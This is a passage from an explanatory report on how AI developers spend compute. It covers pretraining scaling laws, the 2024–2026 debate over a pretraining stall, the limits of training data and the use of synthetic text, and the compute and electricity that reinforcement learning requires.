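| 0.156 | 1.98 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.6 GWh |
| 0.078 | 1.90 | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 | 29 GWh |
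| 0.039 | 1.86 | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1,400 GWh |
| 0.019 | 1.84 | 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 6.8 × 10^28 | 69,000 GWh |

The compute in the third row is about one and a half times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate so far. These figures are extrapolated from a formula fitted to much smaller models, with at most 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows are only illustrations.

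This is why steady progress has meant exponential growth in compute. At fivefold growth a year, the reducible loss falls by about 25% every year and halves every 2.4 years. If a developer instead added the same amount of compute each year, going from 1 unit to 2, then to 3, the gains would shrink. The first increase would lower the reducible loss by 12%, but the step from 10 units to 11 would lower it by less than 2%.

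Developers can improve models with better training methods instead of more compute. A method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute helps as much as ten times the chips, and either one lowers the reducible loss by about a third. Developers can combine the two, and most have tried to.

### The claim that pretraining had stalled

In 2024 and 2025, some observers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, concluded that pretraining had stalled. They thought that making base models larger no longer improved them much, and that progress was coming from reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

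Capability scores from those years are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

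But the claim could mean either that the scaling laws had stopped working, so that more compute no longer lowered the loss, or that developers, for whatever reason, were not producing base models with much lower losses. Progress can seem to stall even when a scaling law holds perfectly. In the table above, a 49-fold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 4%. Raschka held throughout that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning. Outsiders could not determine which was true because the leading companies kept their losses secret.

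### The loss curves of 2026

OpenAI ended that secrecy on 22 November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the losses of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted companies to use loss as a common measure when they agree on safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because the test text came from OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

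METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to 13 of the models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the slower rate, the loss fell by about 0.07 over the roughly three years before the break, no more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The faster rate is based on only about nine months of releases, so it could change a lot with the next few models.

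Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reads the chart as showing that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. This suggests that a bigger model still brought a lower loss during the supposed stall.

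Observers who saw a stall were therefore largely right about what OpenAI had been producing, but any who concluded that the method had reached its limit were wrong.

Part of the flat stretch may come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart does not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and packs more text into each token, so the model makes fewer but harder predictions. If tokens became 5% longer, a loss of 0.91 would rise to about 0.96 with no change in how well the model predicts the text. That would hide about two years of progress at the slower rate. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it. A tokenizer change in 2024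 could make the earlier years look too flat, but it would not produce a steep fall in 2026.

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also slopes downward. Its loss values cannot be compared with OpenAI's, because loss depends on the test text and the tokenizer, but the downward slope is further evidence against a general stall. Neither curve includes the effects of reinforcement learning. Companies can keep improving their models without lowering the loss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models improve this way at about half the speed of the open-weight frontier.

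The broader capability indices did not speed up in 2026 the way the fall in OpenAI's loss did. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but this is still a hypothesis.

### Compute, data or better methods

OpenAI could have lowered its loss by using more compute, better training text or better algorithms. A curve of loss against time cannot separate these, because the loss depends on compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. Ten times the compute would give the same loss as using the original compute ten times as efficiently. Raschka asks for the loss to be plotted against training FLOP instead, which would largely separate the effect of compute from that of efficiency.

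Even the combined size of the change is uncertain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows E for its test set. The company expects further gains as models reach 0.68 to 0.70, so E must be lower than that. If the exponents from the corrected Chinchilla fit apply, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 13 times as much compute, or an equal gain in efficiency, when E is 0.5, and about 125 times when E is 0.65.

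The simplest explanation for the timing is that OpenAI caught up on delayed scaling. In gw's Shortform (2026), the LessWrong commentator gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing capacity all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together, and March is very close to METR's break. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. It also fits the scaling laws, which predict that loss will change little while training runs stay about the same size and fall when they grow. But the explanation is reconstructed from public remarks, and it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of research.

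Better training text could account for much of the research part. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent.

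However, their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, about ten million times less than 10^26. Patel and Han point out that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare, and that many advances in model design were valuable because they made very large runs possible. OpenAI's choice of test text may also matter, because a company that put more code into its training data would do better on a test made of code, even if its models became no better at predicting other text.

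Improvements in algorithms are also hard to separate from compute because some of them help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If a developer adopts such a design while enlarging its runs, the resulting gain can't be attributed to either change alone.

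Large gains in efficiency are possible. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, describes a base model that matched V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic measured loss per byte of text instead of per token, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. Its models still had diminishing returns, with losses on private code of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte at roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The better recipe lowered the whole curve of loss against compute, but each further improvement still required multiplying compute.

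Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The low figures in Anthropic's statement about its training compute support this claim for Anthropic. OpenAI has published no such figure, but if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly right, more compute probably played a larger part at OpenAI.

The difference affects electricity use. If E is 0.5 and OpenAI got from 0.91 to 0.76 only by enlarging its runs, the final run took about 13 times as much energy as GPT-4's would have on the same chips. If it got there only through better data and algorithms, the final run took no more energy than GPT-4's would have on those chips, although the experiments to find those improvements also use compute.

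## Training data: how much there is and how models use it

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so compute grows with either number. Among models whose developers publish both, the growth since GPT-3 has come mostly from tokens. Developers now train on far more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule, because this lets them use smaller models, which are cheaper to run. It also brings them closer to running out of human-written text.

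### From 300 billion tokens to 33 trillion

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is 110 times as many, or growth of about 2.2× a year. Other developers have disclosed training sets of 15 trillion tokens or more, including Moonshot in *Kimi K2* (2025) and NVIDIA in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for Meta's Llama models.

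| Model | Year | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 175 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 2 trillion | 7 billion | 290 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 8 billion | 1,900 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 480 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 20 trillion | 55 billion | 360 |
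| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 |

By the 6ND rule, training V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 31 times as much as GPT-3, even though V4-Pro has fewer than a third as many active parameters.

The last column makes the mixture-of-experts models (the last four rows) look further from the Chinchilla rule than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule of 20 tokens per parameter from dense models, and it isn't obvious whether to count total or active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. V4-Pro has 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter. Llama 3 8B is a dense model, though, and its ratio is nearly 100 times the recommended one.

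Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but other common tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Developers disclose much more about the amount of text than about what is in it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 27 open-weight releases (models that anyone can download). Of these, 23 gave the size of the training data, two gave an adequate breakdown by language, and none gave one by subject.

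### Why developers train small models for so long

The Chinchilla rule leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. If the model will process T tokens over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers, the total is

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

Only N affects the second term, so a developer who expects heavy use can save compute by training a smaller model for longer to reach the same loss. In the Chinchilla formula, a smaller data penalty then offsets the larger size penalty.

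Sardana and colleagues searched for the cheapest combination of model size and training data at different levels of use. In one example, they started with a 30-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla method and assumed it would process 5 trillion tokens.

| | 30 billion parameters, 1.56 trillion training tokens | 16.4 billion parameters, 3.27 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training (6ND) | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
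| Use (2NT) | 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

The two models have the same predicted loss. The smaller one takes 15% more compute to train but 16% less over its lifetime. It makes up for the extra training compute after about 1.5 trillion tokens of use, which ChatGPT's traffic in early 2025 would have reached in three days.

The example relies on Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which had errors. The corrected fit strengthens the case for a smaller model. With that fit, the 30-billion-parameter model needs only about 0.6 trillion training tokens, so inference makes up more of its lifetime compute. The model that reaches the same loss with the least lifetime compute has about 14 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens, and it uses about 31% less compute than the 30-billion-parameter model.

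The saving in money and electricity can be even larger, because utilisation is lower in inference than in training. Sardana and colleagues also calculated costs in dollars, assuming 50% utilisation in training and 1% in generation. For the same 5 trillion tokens of use, the cheapest model had 8.6 billion parameters, was trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, and cost 58% less than the 30-billion-parameter model. The saving would be smaller at Epoch AI's rougher estimate of 10% utilisation in inference.

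All this assumes that small models keep learning from more text. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling as the models trained on more tokens, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. The loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict, so the calculations above probably somewhat overstate the benefit of very long training.

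### When public text might run out

Training for longer uses more text, and the supply of text grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when a single training run would use all the public text that people have written. In the 2024 revision, they estimate the supply from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they get a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They then assume that 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on and that repeating it can make it as useful as three to five times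 as much text, which leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The demand projection starts from training sets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, which had been growing 2.4× a year. Demand is projected to meet supply between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. By then, the largest run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as under the Chinchilla rule, demand would meet supply about a year earlier.

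So far, the published figures are behind this forecast. At 2.4× a year, training sets would have reached 58 trillion tokens in 2026, compared with 33 trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Between Llama 3 and V4-Pro, training sets grew only about 1.5× a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in 2032. If growth returned to 2.4×, they would reach it in 2029.

The largest closed models may be closer to using up the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens as the square root of 20C/6, where C is training compute in FLOP. For GPT-6 Astra, with an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, this gives 56 trillion tokens, or about 125 trillion with five times as many tokens per parameter. If these token counts grew 2.4× a year, they would reach 400 trillion between early 2028 and early 2029. These numbers are rough, since the compute estimate is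 uncertain and some of the compute went to post-training. But they suggest that the forecast is still reasonable and that nobody has used up the supply yet.

Some kinds of text are already scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives high-quality code, mathematics, medical data and text in languages other than English as examples. When NVIDIA updated its collection of code from GitHub for Nemotron 3 Ultra, it found 173 billion new tokens, less than 1% of the tokens it needed for the whole training run.

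### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much this helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made a single pass over 178 billion.

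They fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first,

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Four passes over the same text improve a model as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much new text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. Every pass takes as much compute as the first, so developers who run short of text use more compute for each improvement.

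In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition by comparing each training run that repeated data with runs on new text. A token in its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a new one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes, so developers who train small models for a long time can reuse their data more.

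When the supply of text was fixed in Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Beyond a certain point, extra compute raised the loss, whether it went into more passes or a bigger model. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula cannot represent this because it rests on the assumption that repetition never does harm. Neither study tested models close to frontier size, so four passes is a sensible guide but not a firm limit.

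Developers can repeat some data sources more than others during training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the number of passes over each source, including zero for some that the developers considered but left out.

Kim and colleagues studied how much more a developer could learn from the same text with unlimited compute. With only 200 million tokens, they found that ordinary training soon led models to memorise the text, which raised the loss on new text. It helped to increase weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions also helped. In the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large models, the two changes together matched ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text.

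Training eight models for 16 passes each takes 128 times as much compute as training one model for a single pass. Answering questions need not take more compute, because Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate the eight and kept 83% of the improvement. They expect the benefit to hold with more text, but they tested it on 200 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of a modern training set.

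### Filtering and other sources

Filtering makes better use of the text that exists, and it takes little compute because a small model can do the sorting. A classifier with 100 million parameters could process the entire indexed web for about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of what it took to train V4-Pro. However, strict filters discard most of the text, so developers have to repeat what remains. Strict filtering can still be worthwhile. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which keeping only a tenth of the raw web text gave the best results, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating the best tenth.

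Code can partly replace ordinary text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of data, even when models were tested only on ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images could add the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion. Even if all of this were as useful as text, it would only quadruple the supply, and demand growing 2.4× a year would catch up in less than two years. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold a similar amount, but training on them would seriously violate people's privacy.

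Developers can also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller amounts are affordable. If experts typed at that speed for $50 an hour, a billion tokens would cost about $16 million and a trillion about $16 billion. Paying people to write uses almost no compute, but it is too expensive to supply much of a pretraining set.

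### Text written by models

Models can write far more text than people can, and developers now train new models on a great deal of it. The start-up Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), its data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having a model rewrite good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers or textbook-style prose. SK Telecom used stronger open models, as well as its own, to write new training data for the model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). In *K2-Horizon* (2026), another open release, web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the pretraining data by size. The rest includes worked solutions, reasoning about code and rewritten text.

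Generating synthetic training data uses inference compute. When a model rephrases existing text, the 2N rule applies to the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the originals averaged 1,243 tokens and the rephrased versions averaged 708, so the model processed about 2.8 tokens for each one it wrote.

Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 8 trillion rephrased tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, which excludes the compute used to generate the tokens. Generating them with a small model that has 3 billion active parameters adds 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6%. Using a model as large as the one being trained adds 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which nearly doubles the total. Generation could add more electricity use than these figures indicate if utilisation is low, but processing each page once and rephrasing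 it several times can save compute.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the compute used by a more elaborate method, which also uses reinforcement learning to train the model that generates the text. The method used 5.0 times as much compute as repeating the original text for a model with 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion. Most of that compute still went into pretraining. Training the text generator and generating the text took 26.7% of the total for the smaller model and 19.2% for the larger one.

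Synthetic text can clearly improve models, but it is hard to tell by how much. NVIDIA added synthetic questions to the last part of a training run and raised the score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. But the questions imitated the format of public benchmarks, so some of the gain may have come from practice with that kind of test. Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data most promising in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. They warn that models trained repeatedly on their own output can produce more uniform and less realistic text, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of its web data for this reason.

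Developers can also save compute by sharing synthetic data, which then has to be generated only once. About 70% of the text used to train Motif 3 came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, which includes both filtered and synthetic text.

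## Reinforcement learning and the compute it needs

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own training text, so the supply of human writing limits this stage much less than it limits pretraining. Developers need problems whose answers software can check, and enough compute for the model to attempt each one many times. Early reasoning models used only a few percent as much compute for this stage as for pretraining. By mid-2025, at least one developer seems to have used about as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

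### One training step

DeepSeek set out its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it with RLVR alone to produce a model called R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 problems in mathematics, programming or logic:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, or 512 rollouts in all. The attempts differ because software picks each token partly at random.
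2. Software scores every attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs a program against a set of tests. Attempts also earn credit for marking off the reasoning from the answer in the required format.
3. The software compares each score with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

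The comparison in step 3 is the group-relative advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Here r_i is the score of attempt i and std is the standard deviation of the 16 scores. The advantage A_i sets the direction and strength of the adjustment for every token in that attempt. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

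DeepSeek's method also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy every 400 steps.

When all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Hard problems therefore take a lot of compute to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, all 16 attempts fail 92% of the time.

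R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Why writing the attempts takes so long

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP. Training on that token takes another forward pass and a backward pass, or 6N. Each token of a rollout therefore takes about 8N FLOP, a third more than a token in pretraining. DeepSeek's method adds roughly 2N per token because the reference copy of the model also processes every token.

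Writing accounts for only a quarter of the 8N, but it usually takes longer than the update. The update works on finished text, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. When the model is writing, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token. One fetch can serve many attempts running side by side, but the chips still spend much of their time waiting for data.

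At the utilisation figures used earlier, 10% for inference and 40% for training, a chip running at peak speed could do 20N FLOP in the time it takes to write a token and 15N in the time the update takes. Writing then accounts for 57% of the chip time, or 73% if inference utilisation is 5%. Chips waiting for data still draw much of their full power, so electricity use is probably split similarly. Few developers have measured the electricity split, though Morrison and colleagues did for Olmo 3.

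Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, its utilisation appears to have been low. R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the chips could have done 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in those hours. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the 8N rule gives 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 4% of the maximum. Even if every attempt had run to the longest length DeepSeek allowed, utilisation would have been only 17%.

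Some of the waste comes from waiting for the slowest attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to reduce it. One group of chips generates attempts continuously while another updates the model and sends over the new parameters, even when some attempts are half finished. This method reached about the same final performance as generating and updating in large batches, with less compute.

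### Longer attempts and tool use

Training makes the attempts longer. R1-Zero gradually learned to check and revise its work, and its use of words such as "wait" and "mistake" rose five- to sevenfold. DeepSeek initially capped attempts at 32,768 tokens. When it raised the cap to 65,536 after 8,200 steps, both accuracy and length jumped.

Because of attention, doubling the length of an attempt more than doubles the compute it takes. By the rule from Kaplan and colleagues, an attempt of 65,536 tokens takes about 2.3 times as much compute as one of 32,768 for a model with a width of 8,000.

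Tools add text that the model has to read. Suppose an agent fixing a bug writes 5,000 tokens but also reads 45,000 tokens of code and test results. The model has to process all 50,000, first during the attempt and again during the update, so the attempt takes at least ten times as much compute as one with no tools. Reading is faster than writing, since the chips can process the text in parallel. The tools also need their own hardware. According to notes on Jack Morris's blog post *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, compiling code and running tests can make ordinary processors the bottleneck, which leaves expensive AI chips idle.

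### How far developers have scaled it

Developers rarely say how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and the few disclosures use different units.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 H800-hours, about 3.75% of pretraining | DeepSeek's figures |
| OpenAI o3 | More than ten times as much as o1 | OpenAI, without absolute numbers |
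| Grok 4 | About as much as pretraining | A chart in xAI's launch video |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Less than 10^26 FLOP, including pretraining | Anthropic's statement |

Training the finished DeepSeek-R1 took another 41,000 chip-hours, and creating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. At 1.35 kWh per chip-hour, the rate for Olmo 3's pretraining, it would use about 0.2 GWh, as much electricity as 19 American homes use in a year. These totals exclude V3's pretraining and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model.

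The 3.75% figure, from Khatri and colleagues, compares reinforcement learning with pretraining in chip-hours. V3's pretraining would have taken about 2.7 million chip-hours, or 2.9 to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30–50% utilisation. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, reinforcement learning used only 0.3–0.4% as many FLOP as pretraining. Chip-hours are a better guide to electricity use than FLOP.

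The evidence for Grok 4 comes from Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which reproduces xAI's chart, for which no calculation was published. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute rose roughly tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, so for Grok 3 it may have been around a tenth of pretraining. If half of Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours went to reinforcement learning, that was more than 800 times the total for DeepSeek-R1, released six months earlier.

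Much less is known about 2026. Anthropic has not said how the compute under its limit of 10^26 FLOP divides between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The split affects electricity use because, with the utilisation figures above, reinforcement learning needs 1.75 times as much chip time per FLOP as pretraining. A 10^26 FLOP model with half its compute in reinforcement learning would use up to 140 GWh on H100s, compared with 102 GWh in the earlier example.

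### Why growth was cheap at first

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly because it started so small. In a hypothetical example from Ord, o1's reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Using ten times as much for o3 would have increased total training compute by only 9%. The table continues this example, with pretraining compute fixed at 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the previous row |
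|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in its compute raises the total training bill 5.5-fold, and each later one raises it nearly tenfold. Its growth then has to slow to about the growth rate of the developer's training budget.

Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% in one year, the compute it uses grows 250-fold. The following year, that compute can grow only fivefold if the share stays at 50%, or tenfold if the developer gives up pretraining altogether.

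In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close, and that they had room for perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase. None of them has published the split that would confirm this. After that point, developers can still use their compute better by raising utilisation or choosing better problems, but they can no longer increase the amount a hundredfold without noticeably raising their spending.

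### The S-shaped curve

In pretraining, developers could use scaling laws to predict roughly what a larger run would achieve. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for a similar way to predict results in reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on GB200s, or about 1 GWh of datacentre energy at 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and, every 100 steps, measured how often the model solved them. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

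R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the team's best recipe, B was about 2. With an exponent of 2, a model makes 20% of its possible gain by half of C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid. After that, extra compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes the model, the problems or the method.

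They tested the formula by fitting it to the early part of a run and then letting the run continue. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000. Both predictions extended to less than three times the compute used for the fit, whereas Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest experiment Hoffmann and colleagues used to choose its size.

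The ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other popular adjustments changed only how fast the model approached it. Raising the maximum length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 made the model learn more slowly at first but reach a higher ceiling, and larger batches had the same effect. A developer who wants the best final result therefore has reason to choose settings that need more compute.

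Model size mattered too. The larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, so a stronger base model can greatly reduce the compute needed at this stage.

It is less clear how far the curve applies to frontier models. The model saw the training problems repeatedly, and the test problems came from the same collection, so part of the ceiling may reflect a limited supply of problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs stop long before they level off. It finds that a simpler law, in which the score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute, fits about as well. Both laws predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute used for the fit, but did worse on coding and planning.

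### Gains that pretraining loss does not measure

Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so Kaplan compared models with similar losses to show how much the measure leaves out. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures, with scores from a capability index called AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
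| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. Epoch AI reports that the best score on a similar index of its own has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, a 22-point gain would take almost four years, but OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o.

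GPT-4.5, by contrast, has a clearly lower loss than o3, but its score is 12 points worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern as GPT-4o and o3, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The exact share can't be determined from this comparison, because the models also differ in other parts of their post-training and o3 writes far more tokens before it answers. But the base models' ability to predict text had barely changed, so the improvement must have come from something after pretraining. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

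In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's capability scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both speed-ups. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

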